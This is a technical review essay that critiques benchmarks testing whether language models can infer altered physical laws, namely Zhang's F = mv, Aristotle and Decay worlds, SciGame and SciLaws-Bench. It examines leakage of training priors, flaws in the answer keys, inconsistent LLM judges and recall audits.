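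Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the first stage in four of five trials, and Zhang says that each time it reverted to $F = ma$ instead of finding the new law. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because in the later stages of three of those four trials, Gemini made all five predictions correctly, which a model using Newton's law could not do. Some of the first-stage failures may have come from a banned word, a missing condition, or a Newtonian phrase that didn't affect the later reasoning.

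The predicted ratios support this more favourable reading. Three of the five situations require a ratio, which gives 45 predictions across the 15 trials, and none of them combined the right direction with a ratio from real physics. A model that had reverted to Newtonian physics would have answered 4 or 1.41 instead of 2. In this world, where the evidence was clear and the arithmetic easy, the models' memory of the real law did not distort their ratios.

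The altered law resembles one of Aristotle's, although the repository describes it as having no historical precedent. *Is General Relativity a (partial) Return of Aristotelian Physics?* (2016) points out that Aristotle made the force on a pushed object proportional to its velocity. A model's training data may include many accounts of that idea, but the model would still need the observations to infer that boulders and pebbles fall together, which Aristotle denied.

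### Aristotle's world and leaks in words

The observations for the second world describe ordinary scenes. An iron ball dropped from a tower lands before a dried pea. A cart slows down after the pusher lets go, smoke rises, and a pebble sinks slowly through honey. An arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bow. The model is supposed to explain these without modern physics. Its rules must include, for instance, that heavier objects fall faster and that the Sun and stars need separate treatment. The model must also either explain the arrow's flight or admit that it is a problem for its rules.

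Zhang expected the main difficulty to be the model's prior. Textbooks discuss Aristotle's physics mostly to refute it, so a model has to set aside what it has read. Most of the evidence that models failed to do this comes from their word choice. Claude Opus 4.7 called some objects "denser", although density was a banned concept. It also wrote that an object "speeds up, slows down, or holds steady", although no observation described speed changing during a fall. In another answer, it wrote that it would not "silently import a standard-physics answer" about a falling feather, and lost credit for mentioning that answer.

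These cases differ in seriousness. A model that describes a change of speed nobody observed adds a claim to the theory. A model that calls iron denser than wood is using everyday language, and one that says it will avoid the textbook answer is openly setting that answer aside. Modern physics in a model's wording shows only that the model knows modern physics, unless it also changes a rule or a prediction, which would show that the knowledge replaced inference.

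A deeper problem is that all the observations are true of our own world, or near enough for a casual observer. Carlo Rovelli argues in *Aristotle's Physics* (2013) that Aristotle's theory is a correct approximation of Newton's for objects moving through air or water. A Newtonian explanation therefore fits the observations at least as well as the expected one. This means the observations cannot identify Aristotle's rules, and a model that gives a Newtonian explanation has not reasoned incorrectly from them.

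The prediction questions add to this problem because some of the expected answers don't follow from the observations. One question is about a feather in a chamber with no air. The expected answer is that such a chamber cannot exist, because Aristotle rejected the vacuum, but none of the 12 observations mentions empty space. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted that the feather would fall straight down. Zhang counts this as a leak, but it is a reasonable extrapolation from the observations that a thicker substance slows a falling object and a breeze pushes a feather sideways. The expected answer to another question is that a stone of twice the weight sinks in about half the time, but the observations don't specify how much faster heavier objects fall.

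A model that recognises Aristotle's physics can give both answers from memory. Recall may therefore help a model pass in this world, although altered laws were meant to prevent that. GPT-5.5's four passes could reflect skill at setting modern physics aside or knowledge of ancient physics.

Some wrong predictions didn't come from Newton's law. In two trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted that an arrow would fall straight down as soon as it left the bow, which one of the observations directly contradicts. Gemini probably applied too widely the rule that things stop moving when nothing pushes them.

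### Decay World

The third world has one strange rule. If a quantity starts at $q_0$, then after $t$ seconds it is

$$q(t) = q_0 \times 0.99^t.$$

Friction, air resistance and every other ordinary cause of slowing are absent. Three of the ten observations contain numbers. A weight on a spring starts with swings of 10 cm, which shrink to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Sealed hot water cools from 353 to 319 kelvin in 10 seconds. A top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds. All three give the same fraction for each second:

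$$\left(\frac{3.7}{10}\right)^{1/100} \approx \left(\frac{319}{353}\right)^{1/10} \approx \left(\frac{60.5}{100}\right)^{1/50} \approx 0.990.$$

The main clue to a constant fractional loss is that one rate, 1% a second, explains a spring, a cup of water and a top. Each system has only two readings, which cannot show the shape of a decline. A fixed loss of 0.063 cm a second would also take the spring from 10 to 3.7 cm. A fixed loss even fits better with another observation, that a rolling sphere comes to rest, because a quantity that loses 1% a second never quite reaches zero.

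The agreement also depends on measuring temperature on the absolute scale. In Celsius, the water cools from about 80 to 46 degrees, which is a loss of 5.4% a second. The observation specifies the absolute scale, so this part of the test is sound.

The models failed the first stage in eight of 15 trials. The most common reason, in four of the eight, was that they did not state a single rate that applied to every system. In most of the other seven trials, they passed the first stage but failed the second.

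Four questions in the prediction stage require a numerical answer, which makes 60 predictions across 15 trials. Zhang reports that 37 were correct and that the other 23 had the right direction but used a ratio from real physics. The study's main finding is this contrast between good qualitative and poor quantitative reasoning, but the evidence for good qualitative reasoning is weak. The observations already include pendulums losing height, sealed water cooling, tops slowing down and orbits shrinking, so a model could get every direction right by repeating them.

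According to Zhang, the typical leak treats energy as the thing that decays. One question concerns a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. Under the rule, it slows to 73 after 100 seconds. If its energy lost 1% a second instead, its spin rate, which depends on the square root of the energy, would fall only about half as fast and end at 121. This is a genuine error, because the observation of the spinning top shows that the spin rate itself loses 1% a second. A question about sealed tea can't detect the same mistake. Temperature is roughly proportional to heat energy, so both rules lead from 400 to 219 kelvin in a minute. (That is −54 °C, and the expected answer ignores the fact that tea freezes on the way.)

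### Three quantities that cannot all shrink

Zhang's rule for Decay World is that "every directly measurable physical quantity" falls by 1% a second. Taken literally, this is impossible. When a top's spin rate falls by 1%, the time it takes to turn once, which a stopwatch can measure, grows by about 1%.

Orbits have the same problem. An object that circles at radius $r$ with speed $v$ and period $T$ obeys

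$$v = \frac{2\pi r}{T},$$

which is only the definition of speed applied to a circle. If all three quantities shrink to 0.99 of their value, the left side becomes $0.99v$. On the right, the two factors of 0.99 cancel and the value does not change. At most two of the three can shrink at the common rate. If the radius is one of them, the third quantity stays constant. If speed and period both lose 1%, the radius loses about 2%.

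The rule in dongzhang84's repository is narrower, applying only to the size of oscillations, absolute temperature, rotation rate and orbital radius. This avoids the contradiction, but the model isn't given the list and has to infer which quantities decay.

This matters for the fourth numerical question, in which a marble orbits a heavy sphere at a radius of 1 metre and the model has to give the radius after 60 seconds. The expected answer is $0.99^{60} \approx 0.55$ metres. The only observation about an orbit is that its radius slowly decreases, with no numbers given. Three others involve a loss of speed: a rolling sphere slows down, a cannon shot slows in flight, and a falling ball approaches a maximum speed. A model can reasonably conclude that speed is among the quantities that decay, and work out how that changes an orbit.

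The answer depends on how the rule is applied. If it means that the marble's measured speed falls, the orbit cannot shrink, because under ordinary gravity a slower circular orbit is a wider one. If it instead means a continual slowing effect, it acts like air drag on a satellite. *Basic Celestial Mechanics* (2016) explains that a satellite in thin air gets faster, because it sinks and gravity more than restores the speed it lost.

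The documentation of ORBITM, a program for planning satellite orbits, gives the rate of sinking as the deceleration multiplied by the period and divided by $\pi$. If the marble loses a fraction $\lambda \approx 0.01$ of its speed each second, the deceleration is $\lambda v$ and

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\frac{\lambda v\,T}{\pi} = -\frac{\lambda v}{\pi}\cdot\frac{2\pi r}{v} = -2\lambda r.$$

The radius then shrinks by about 2% a second and reaches 0.30 metres after a minute. This assumes that the pull on the marble weakens with the square of the distance, which the observations don't say. The same slowing gives other results for other pulls:

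| Pull on the marble | Radius after 60 seconds |
|---|---|
| Weakens as $1/r^2$ | 0.30 m |
| Weakens as $1/r$ | 0.55 m |
| Grows in proportion to $r$, like a spring | 0.74 m |

An energy leak can also produce the expected answer. Because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, removing 1% of it each second slows the marble by about 0.5% a second, and under an inverse-square pull the radius falls by 1% a second, to 0.55 metres. A model could therefore be marked correct while using the reasoning that the question was meant to catch.

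There is a good case for extending the common rate, which appears in three kinds of system, to the orbit's radius, which gives 0.55 metres. A model could also reasonably apply the rate to speed and then use ordinary mechanics, which gives 0.30 metres. In Zhang's own description of Decay World, gravity and the rest of mechanics behave normally. The observations do not settle which answer is right, so this question cannot separate a leak from a valid inference.

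### How many leaks remain

The paper does not report how many of the 23 leaks were orbit answers. Each of the 15 trials contains one orbit question, and one trial passed every prediction, so at most 14 leaks concern the orbit. At least nine must concern the pendulum, the tea or the flywheel, where the observations include a rate for a similar quantity. The number of secure errors is therefore between nine and 23, and without the orbit question the error rate is at least 9 out of 45, or 20%.

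The orbit may well account for many of them. According to dongzhang84's repository, models "derive radius from sideways speed", and the world was designed to trap them into doing so.

Dropping the question could also change the zero in the table of results. Only three trials in Decay World passed the first two stages, two by Claude Opus 4.7 and one by GPT-5.5. If the orbit was their only mistake, the total would rise to 3 of 15, still the lowest of the three worlds.

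Even the definite errors are hard to compare with the zero errors out of 45 in the F = mv world, where each answer was simply double a quantity that appeared in the observations. Decay World requires a model to find a rate, raise it to a power and decide which quantity it applies to, while avoiding more than 20 banned terms. Zhang attributes the errors to having to apply one rule across several areas of physics, but any of these differences could also have contributed.

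### Reviews that found nothing wrong

In the last stage, the model receives its earlier answers and five questions, such as whether it changed framework, used ideas that the observations did not support, or made predictions that do not follow from its rules. In Zhang's trials with at least one failure in the first three stages, the model reported no earlier error in 5 of 6 trials in the F = mv world (83%), 7 of 9 in Aristotle's (78%) and 10 of 15 in Decay World (67%).

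These reviews were poor at finding failures, but the models did not know the marking criteria, and the inputs listed for this stage do not include the original observations. A model that had left out a required condition could therefore find its rules and predictions consistent and truthfully say so. Some of the failures may also have come from errors in the answer key. The ten missed failures include all three Decay World trials that failed only at the prediction stage. If the orbit question caused those three, the reviews missed 7 of 12 failures rather than 10 of 15.

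### Judges in an altered world

A language model grading answers about an altered world has the same difficulty as the model taking the test, because it has to apply an answer key that contradicts its training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *Judging Against the Reference*, using ordinary factual questions. They replaced each reference answer with a wrong one and asked language models to judge whether a response matched it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that did match. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

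Newer judges may thus have largely overcome the simplest form of the problem. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that it could persist in stronger models, citing evidence that GPT-5.2 was especially affected by conflicts between its knowledge and a supplied text. That evidence comes from answering questions rather than marking. Applying Zhang's criteria is also much harder than comparing two names, since a judge has to decide whether a set of rules in unusual language implies a given condition.

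The human review showed how unstable the two judges were. Whenever they disagreed, the reviewer's verdict matched one of them:

| World | Disagreements compared | Claude judge right | OpenAI judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The better judge in Aristotle's world was the worse one in the other two. These figures cover only disputed answers, so they don't measure how often both judges made the same mistake. The figures for Aristotle and F = mv also come from an earlier round of trials than the main results.

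In Decay World, the OpenAI judge had particular trouble applying the list of banned words. It sometimes reported a word that wasn't in the answer, and more often objected to a word that was in the answer but not on the list. Zhang found one of these errors in 16 of its 18 disputed verdicts. Six of the 18 were still correct, so at least four were correct for a bad reason. The list was long, and an answer about things that shrink and slow down naturally comes close to terms such as "damping" and "dissipation". A simple program that searched each answer for the listed words would have avoided nearly all of these errors, because applying the rule takes hardly any judgement.

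### What five trials can support

Zhang presents the results of the 45 trials as descriptive, not as a ranking of the models. Each model had only five trials in each world, so Claude's three passes against Gemini's one in the F = mv world could easily be chance. There is also only one world at each level of difficulty, so the effect of the level can't be separated from the effect of that particular world. The judges come from the same families as two of the tested models and may have favoured those models. Gemini, which did worst, had no judge from its own family.

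GPT-5.5's record on the physics of the F = mv world is firmer, because a model with an even chance of success in each trial would succeed in all five only about 3% of the time. The 45 ratios in that world depend even less on the judges, because anyone can check whether a model wrote 2 or 4. Answers to the flywheel and pendulum questions in Decay World are similarly easy to check, and a breakdown of the 23 leaks by question would show how much of the main finding depends on those questions.

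## Real and altered versions of the same law: SciGame and SciLaws-Bench

When a model fails in an altered world, the alteration may not be the cause. NewtonBench and Zhang's study cannot show whether it is, because neither compares its altered worlds with matching real ones. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around that comparison. Every real relation has an altered version, and the two differ only in the law that produces the measurements.

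### Twins with the same controls

SciGame has 44 relations. Twenty are classical, such as the law of the pendulum and Ohm's law, and the other 24 come from 23 journal papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. For each relation, a simulator lets the solver set some inputs and read some outputs. Each relation also has a twin with the same inputs, ranges and outputs, but with the law altered much as in NewtonBench.

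One of the recent relations concerns davemaoite, a mineral deep in the Earth. Its crystal structure changes at a temperature $T$ (in kelvin) that rises with the pressure $P$ (in gigapascals). The twin bends this straight line but keeps its two ends in place:

$$\text{original:}\quad T = 533 + 2.4\,P$$

$$\text{altered:}\quad T = 533 + 2.4\left[36 + \frac{(P-36)^2}{88}\right]$$

| Pressure | Original | Altered |
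|---|---|---|
| 36 | 619 | 619 |
| 80 | 725 | 672 |
| 124 | 831 | 831 |

A solver that measured only at the lowest and highest pressures could not tell the two worlds apart, but one measurement in the middle would be enough, because their temperatures there differ by 53 kelvin.

Each world has two kinds of task. In an identification task, the prompt contains both formulas, $g$ for the original and $g'$ for the twin, combined as $(1-s)\,g + s\,g'$. The solver has to work out whether $s$ is 0 or 1. In a discovery task, the solver receives no formulas and has to write its own.

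Under the three protocols, the solver gets no observations, gets a fixed set (four in the main results), or chooses its own experiments one after another. In the third, it must keep at least two hypotheses, assign a confidence to each, and predict the result of every experiment under each hypothesis. It must stop once its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a set threshold.

Zhao and colleagues measure success in two ways. The looser standard requires every prediction on a hidden set of inputs to fall within a stated tolerance. The stricter one also requires the submitted formula to match the true one exactly. They tested nine models, with three runs of each task. The simulators add no noise, but they round some readings.

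### Answers without any evidence

In discovery tasks without observations, the nine models wrote the exact formula for the classical originals in an average of 30% of runs and made predictions within tolerance in 49%. No model met either standard on the altered twins.

Without data, no model produced an exact formula for any of the recent originals. The models' predictions still met the tolerance in 11% of runs on average, and GPT-6 Astra's did so in 24%. The models are unlikely to have been trained on the papers, because Zhao and colleagues kept a paper only if its first preprint and journal publication both came after the model's reported knowledge cutoff, which is 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra.

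A recent paper can still contain an old formula. One of the 24 relations describes how a difference between the decays of certain particles and their antiparticles changes with time $t$:

$$A = 0.82\,\sin(0.507\,t) + 0.13\,\cos(0.507\,t).$$

Particle physicists have used this combination of a sine and a cosine for decades and already knew its frequency, 0.507. The new measurement supplied the coefficients of the sine and cosine. A model that has learned the subject can fill in everything else from memory and needs only two readings to find the two coefficients.

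*Priced Guidance* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much a cutoff date achieves. In its audit, Claude Opus 5 described the methods and findings of 849 papers from their titles alone, and a second model scored each description from 0 to 100. The monthly average fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December. This sharp drop suggests that the model had learned about the earlier papers in training. But the December average also suggests that a model can guess a good deal about a paper it has not read from its title.

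### Whether familiar laws do the harm

Zhao and colleagues report that average strict success with four fixed observations was 58.6% on the classical laws and 0% on their altered twins. For the recent relations, it was 21.3% on the originals and 8.9% on the altered twins. The individual scores in their table give somewhat lower averages of 52.4% for the classical laws, 17.0% for the recent relations and 8.6% for their altered twins. The table below uses these lower averages and covers only discovery tasks.

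| Law | Nine models, four observations: exact | Nine models, four observations: within tolerance | GPT-6 Astra, own experiments: exact | GPT-6 Astra, own experiments: within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, original | 52.4% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 100% |
| Classical, altered | 0% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 95.0% |
| Recent, original | 17.0% | 52.5% | 19.4% | 100% |
| Recent, altered | 8.6% | 25.8% | 16.7% | 98.6% |

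The models do best on the classical laws in their original form and worst on the same laws in their altered form. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the original laws keeps the models from accepting the altered ones. But that familiarity does harm only if a solver without it would have done better, and such a solver would have had little chance with four observations.

The pendulum shows why. A real pendulum of length $L$ metres has a period of $2.006\sqrt{L}$ seconds, whatever the mass $m$ of its bob. The appendix lists three changes to this law: the period starts to depend on $m^{0.25}$, a power of 1.2 comes in, and length and mass interact. It calls the list a "lineage", which suggests that the twin combines all three. The altered law would then look something like

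$$T = T_0\,\bigl(L^{0.5}\,m^{0.25}\bigr)^{1.2}\,\bigl(1 + c\,u_L u_m\bigr),$$

where $u_L$ and $u_m$ are the length and mass rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Even a solver that guessed this form would have four constants to find: $T_0$, $c$ and the two exponents. Four observations could fix the constants but would leave nothing to test the form with. The solver would also have to assume that the angle of release, a third input, makes no difference.

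Four observations are often too few to determine the original laws too. Poiseuille's law gives the flow through a tube from the pressure, the tube's radius and length, and the liquid's viscosity. A solver that knew only that the law was a product of powers would have to find five numbers, four exponents and a constant, from four observations. The models do well on such laws because they already know the exponents. Much of the drop from 52.4% to zero may therefore come from losing a correct prior rather than from being misled by a wrong one.

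The difference between the classical and recent twins has a similar explanation. Half of the recent relations have a single input, compared with one of the 20 classical ones, so four observations constrain the recent relations more. Some of the recent alterations are also slight. In a formula for turbulence, the twin only quadruples one correction term. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections use different kinds of alteration, which makes the comparison between them poor evidence about familiarity.

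### Testing the explanation with the other results

The identification tasks test more directly whether a model's prior keeps it from accepting an altered law. If it does, the model should also choose the wrong formula when shown both the original and the altered one. With four observations, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 met the tolerance in every run on the classical laws, both original and altered. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 100% of runs on the original laws and 95% on the altered ones. These models accepted an unfamiliar law in nearly every run when they could see it, so their failures in discovery tasks must have come mainly from being unable to construct it.

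The other five models appear to have relied more on the prior. DeepSeek-V4 Flash fell from 96.7% on the originals to 58.3% on the twins, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95.0% to 45.0%. The combined formula and the number of observations were the same in both worlds, so a more complicated law cannot explain the gap. These models may have defaulted to the formula they knew, or to $s = 0$, which removes half of the expression and always gives the original. The gap narrowed on the recent relations, where the models had less reason to prefer the original, but it did not disappear.

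Doubling the fixed observations from four to eight raised GPT-6 Astra's looser success rate on the recent altered laws from 41.7% to 65.3%. When the model chose its own experiments, it reached 98.6% on these laws and 95.0% on the classical twins. The improvement confirms that four observations were too few, but it cannot by itself separate the two explanations, because extra data would also overcome a strong prior.

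The prediction scores show that the models used the data they had. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \bar e},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average error as a multiple of the tolerance, so an average error exactly as large as the tolerance gives 0.5. On the recent altered laws, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.09 with no observations, 0.48 with four and 0.79 with its own experiments. A model that clung to its first expectation would not have improved so much after four readings.

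The strict standard accounts for most of the remaining failures. GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered classical worlds within tolerance in 57 of 60 runs but wrote the exact formula in only one. It could not have made these predictions with the textbook laws, because Zhao and colleagues checked that each original law fails the prediction test in the matching altered world. When they classified GPT-6 Astra's failures, the most common fault was a missing exact equation, at 48%. Strong models tended to fit polynomials to the data instead of finding the law's form.

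The standard is also hard to meet for reasons unrelated to discovery. In the identification tasks on recent originals, the prompt already contained the correct formula. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments, it made accurate predictions in 97.2% of these runs, but its formula counted as exact in only 48.6%. Some of the recent formulas are very long, and one requires solving a fourth-degree equation. If half the runs fail to reproduce a formula the model was shown, a low discovery score is weak evidence of how well the model understood the law.

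When GPT-6 Astra ran its own experiments on the recent relations, it found an exact formula in 14 of 72 runs with the originals and 12 of 72 with the altered twins. With enough evidence, the alteration itself made almost no difference there. The gap was much larger for the classical relations, at 38 of 60 with the originals and 1 of 60 with the twins, but those twins seem to have several changes at once, and the model can recall the original formulas outright.

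A designer can check in advance whether the observations are sufficient. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) describes a case in which two hidden properties of a system affect the measurements only through their product. Observations of one system then reveal only the product, while observations of a family of systems with different values reveal both properties. A calculation can show which situation applies before any agent starts. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (2026) proposes another check that needs little computation, a single number computed from the data that shows whether the data separate the candidate terms. SciGame's check that the twins fail on each other's data is weaker, because it shows that two particular laws differ somewhere but not that four observations can single out one law from all its rivals.

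### Choosing the experiments

An altered law about enzymes shows how a good experiment can help. In the original law, the reaction rate is proportional to $S/(1+S)$, where $S$ is the concentration of the substance the enzyme acts on. One of the changes adds a term to the denominator, giving $S/(1+S+0.25S^2)$. This lowers the rate by 0.2% at $S = 0.1$, 11% at $S = 1$ and 69% at $S = 10$, so a solver that never tries high concentrations will miss the change.

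*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example, in which two explanations of how a drug slows an enzyme fit the first measurements equally well. In the paper's method, a language model proposes formulas, and a numerical program calculates how plausible each one is and which experiment would be most informative. With Claude Opus 5.5 proposing the formulas, the method predicted better and recovered exact forms more often than other agents on four benchmarks, including NewtonBench.

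In SciGame, choosing their own observations helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on the recent altered laws, by the looser criterion, fell from 30.6% with four fixed observations to 5.6% when it chose its own. The stopping rule is one likely reason, because a model that becomes too confident after one or two readings has to stop, and most runs across all the tasks stopped that early. Qwen3.6 Plus fell from 41.7% to 1.7% even on classical originals with both formulas in the prompt. Such a large drop on an easy task suggests trouble with the procedure rather than with the physics.

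Altered laws also took more observations to find. Successful discovery runs mostly needed three to six observations on the recent originals and 9 to 64 on their altered versions, though GPT-6 Astra sometimes used more than 256. A low limit on observations would therefore have changed GPT-6 Astra's result substantially. After eight experiments that it chose itself, it had solved only 30.6% of the altered recent tasks, less than half its success rate with eight fixed observations.

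SciGame also scores explanations, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. In the same recent altered worlds, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.815 out of 1 for its explanations but scored 0.060 for its predictions. The rubric gives credit for correctly stating which inputs matter and in which direction, which a model can do without having a usable formula.

### A hidden term in a published formula

SciGame's clean measurements make its worlds simpler than most real experiments. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* describes SciLaws-Bench (September 2026), which has messier data. Its 118 problems come from six disciplines and are based on 381 papers and about eight million data points. Each problem is used in two settings. In the "real" setting, a model receives existing scientific data and tries to find a formula that beats the best published one. In the "parallel" setting, it experiments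 on a simulator whose law is a published formula with a new structural change, usually an added term.

To make the hidden law, several AI agents propose changes to a published formula. Automatic checks remove those that fit the source data badly, break known scientific constraints or do not run. A judge then picks a variant that is simple and physically plausible. In one case, the published formula predicts how strongly the ground shakes in an earthquake, and an added term describes how rock absorbs the waves over distance.

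The noise comes from the source data. The SciLaws-Bench team fit the hidden law to the real measurements and take the leftover errors. They subtract any local trend in these errors, since a trend would amount to a second hidden law, and then add randomly chosen errors from nearby conditions to the simulator's output. If the errors are too large, they shrink them by the factor

$$\alpha = \min\left\{1,\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{v_f}{v_r}}\right\},$$

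where $v_f$ is the variance of the law's own values and $v_r$ is the variance of the errors. If $v_f = 9$ and $v_r = 4$, then $\alpha = 0.5$. Halving the errors reduces their variance from 4 to 1, so the law accounts for 90% of the total variation.

This limits the noise relative to the whole law, but the difficulty of detecting the new term depends on its size. If the term contributes 1% of the law's variance, the noise could have 11 times the term's variance, and the solver would need many well-placed measurements to detect the term. A solver has ten rounds, and in total can measure about as many different conditions as there are records in the matching real task's training data.

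Unlike SciGame, SciLaws-Bench has no simulator that runs the unaltered formula. It therefore cannot show directly how much the new term costs a model. Its scoring scale provides a partial substitute:

| Score | What the submitted formula contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing valid or relevant |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the new terms |
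| 1 | The complete hidden law |

GPT-5.4-mini assigns these scores. Its score exactly matched the consensus of five human experts on two thirds of 135 sampled answers and was within one level on 98.5%. So an average over 118 problems is fairly reliable, but a single score might easily be off by one level, such as 0.75 instead of 0.5 or 1.

### What the leading scores mean

GPT-6 scored 72.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.7%, the two highest scores among 14 models. Both used medium reasoning effort, so these may not be their best results. A model that submitted the published formula every time would score 50% without finding any of the new structure, and seven of the models scored below 50%.

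On this scale, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 8.7 points more than the published formulas alone would earn. GPT-6 did much better, recovering the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems, which contributed 42 of its 72.5 points. The other 58% contributed about 30 points, an average of 0.53 per problem, which is close to what the published formula alone would earn. On those problems, GPT-6 therefore seems to have got little further, on average, than the known part of the law.

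For the known part, the solver still has to remember the published formula or infer it from its measurements, because the prompt does not contain the formula.

### The recall audit

SciLaws-Bench tested which formulas the models could remember by giving each model the names, units and typical ranges of the variables, but no data, and asking for the standard formula. Each model made five attempts, and a formula counted as recalled if at least three attempts had the same structure as the best published formula.

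Of the 118 formulas, 11 were recalled by all 14 models and 46 by none. The 11 include the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, and the Gutenberg–Richter law for the frequency of earthquakes. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most formulas (44.1%), while GPT-6 recalled 33.9%. To check the method, the team repeated the audit with the formulas from *AI Feynman*, and GPT-6 recalled 76.0% of them.

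An audit without data gives clearer evidence of recall than a successful search does. *LLM-ACES* (2026) treats its exact recovery of 31 of 120 Feynman equations as a sign of recall. But its model received information about how well its previous best equation had fitted, so it might have found some of the 31 by trial and error.

A failure in the audit is weaker evidence than a success, because a model may know several formulas for the same quantity and write down a different one, or recognise the right one only after seeing the data. The team partly allowed for this by also accepting other published formulas that fitted the data well, but this raised the recall rate by only half a percentage point. The 46 formulas are better described as hard to retrieve without data than as absent from the models' training.

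The two groups make it possible to compare known structure with new structure. The figures are averages over all 14 models:

| Result | 11 formulas that every model recalled | 46 formulas that no model recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator: at least the published formula | 92% | 61% |
| Simulator: complete hidden law | 12–13% | 12–13% |
| Real data: better than the best published formula | 12% | 36% |
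| Real data: about equal to it | 49% | 16% |

Recall clearly helped with recovering the published part of a law, but it made no visible difference to how often the complete law was recovered. This supports the claim that the new terms test something other than memory of the original. For example, GPT-6 recovered the complete law for 39% of the 46 formulas that were not recalled and 42% of all formulas.

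The same figures offer weak evidence that a familiar formula can hold a model back. Of the runs that found at least the published formula, about 14% in the recalled group and about 20% in the other group went on to find the complete law. Models that recognised a law may have stopped looking once it fitted roughly. But the recalled group has only 11 problems, and their hidden terms may have been harder to find. All 14 models found the Beer–Lambert law, but none found what had been added to it.

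The results on real data are also ambiguous. A model may only tie with the best formula because it remembers that formula and submits it, but famous formulas may also leave less room for improvement. For example, GPT-5.5 only tied with the standard formula for gravity at different latitudes, but that formula is the exact solution for an idealised Earth, so a tie was probably the best available result.

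### Fitting real data and finding hidden structure

Both settings use the same 118 problems, so their scores can be compared to see whether success with an altered law goes with success on the real data behind it. Across the 14 models, average scores in the two settings have a correlation of 0.83, so models that did well in one generally did well in the other. But across individual problems, GPT-6's scores in the two settings have a correlation of only 0.06, so whether it found the hidden law in a problem barely predicts how well it fitted the real data for that problem.

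The correlation is low partly because the two scores measure different things. The score on real data is based on prediction and depends on how good the best published formula already is. The simulator score does not take prediction into account and has only five levels. Each problem was run only once in each setting, so chance would also weaken any relationship. The low correlation therefore does not show that the two skills are unrelated.

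Results on the real data and in the simulator can differ widely, as they did for the record of atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1958. On the real data, GPT-5.5 combined a cubic trend with three seasonal waves and beat the best published formula, scoring 0.78, where 0.5 is a tie. In the simulator, the hidden law was an exponential rise. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential but then submitted a quadratic, which scored 0.25. The quadratic rises by about 113 parts per million over the period. By a rough calculation, an exponential with similar slope and curvature would stay within about 1.2 parts per million of it.

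The opposite happened with the refractive index $n$ of crystals, which measures how strongly they bend light of wavelength $\lambda$. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.21 on the real data, where its formula had to work for three materials it had not seen. In the simulator, it recovered the complete hidden law:

$$n^2 = A + \frac{B}{\lambda^2 - C} + D\lambda^2.$$

Formulas of this type are common in reference tables for optical crystals. The team chose physically plausible hidden terms, and scientists have often written such terms down before. GPT-5.5 compared several families of formulas and added the last term when the simpler ones fitted less well, so the data guided its choice. But it may have already known the finished formula, and an audit that tests only recall of the published starting point would not detect that.

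## Predicting randomly generated systems from number sequences

SciGame and SciLaws-Bench tell a model which quantities it is measuring, and a name can be enough for the model to recall a formula. The most minimal tests of in-context physical inference remove the names too. A program generates a system's equations at random and runs them. The model receives the resulting numbers, usually with no units, description or instruction, and has to continue the sequence. This leaves very little for the model to recall, but examiners also learn less from its answer, because it is a continuation of the numbers instead of a formula.

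### Drawing a system at random

The simplest recipe uses a random matrix. The system's state is a short list of numbers, and at every step the program multiplies it by the same matrix $W$. Suppose the program draws

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ -0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

and starts from the state (10, 0). The next states are (5, −3), (1.3, −3.9) and (−0.91, −3.51). If the model receives only the first number of each state, its prompt is 10, 5, 1.3, −0.91, and the correct continuation is −1.859.

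The model can work this out without the second number. In a system like this, each visible value is a fixed mixture of the two before it, $x_{t+2} = a\,x_{t+1} + b\,x_t$. The four known values give two equations:

$$1.3 = 5a + 10b, \qquad -0.91 = 1.3a + 5b.$$

Their solution is $a = 1.3$ and $b = -0.52$, so the next value is $1.3 \times (-0.91) - 0.52 \times 1.3 = -1.859$.

A model can forecast this system perfectly even though it cannot identify the matrix $W$ from the visible sequence. If the program had drawn 0.8 instead of 0.4 and −0.15 instead of −0.3, the hidden number would have been half as large, but the visible sequence would have been exactly the same.

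Researchers usually restrict which systems can be drawn at random so that the numbers don't grow without limit. In *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025) study matrices that shrink every state a little, and add random noise at each step to keep the system moving. Another kind of random system is a Markov chain, which jumps between a few states according to a randomly generated table of probabilities.

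A third recipe recombines known equations. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, started with 129 published chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow quickly. Their program picks two systems, $f_a$ and $f_b$, slightly changes their constants at random and lets the first drive the second:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_a(x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \kappa_b f_b(y) + \kappa_a f_a(x).$$

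The factors $\kappa_a$ and $\kappa_b$ put the two on a similar scale. The program discards combinations that settle down, repeat or grow without bound. These recombined systems still contain parts of published ones, so unlike the random matrices and tables, they are not entirely synthetic laws.

### A language model reading numbers

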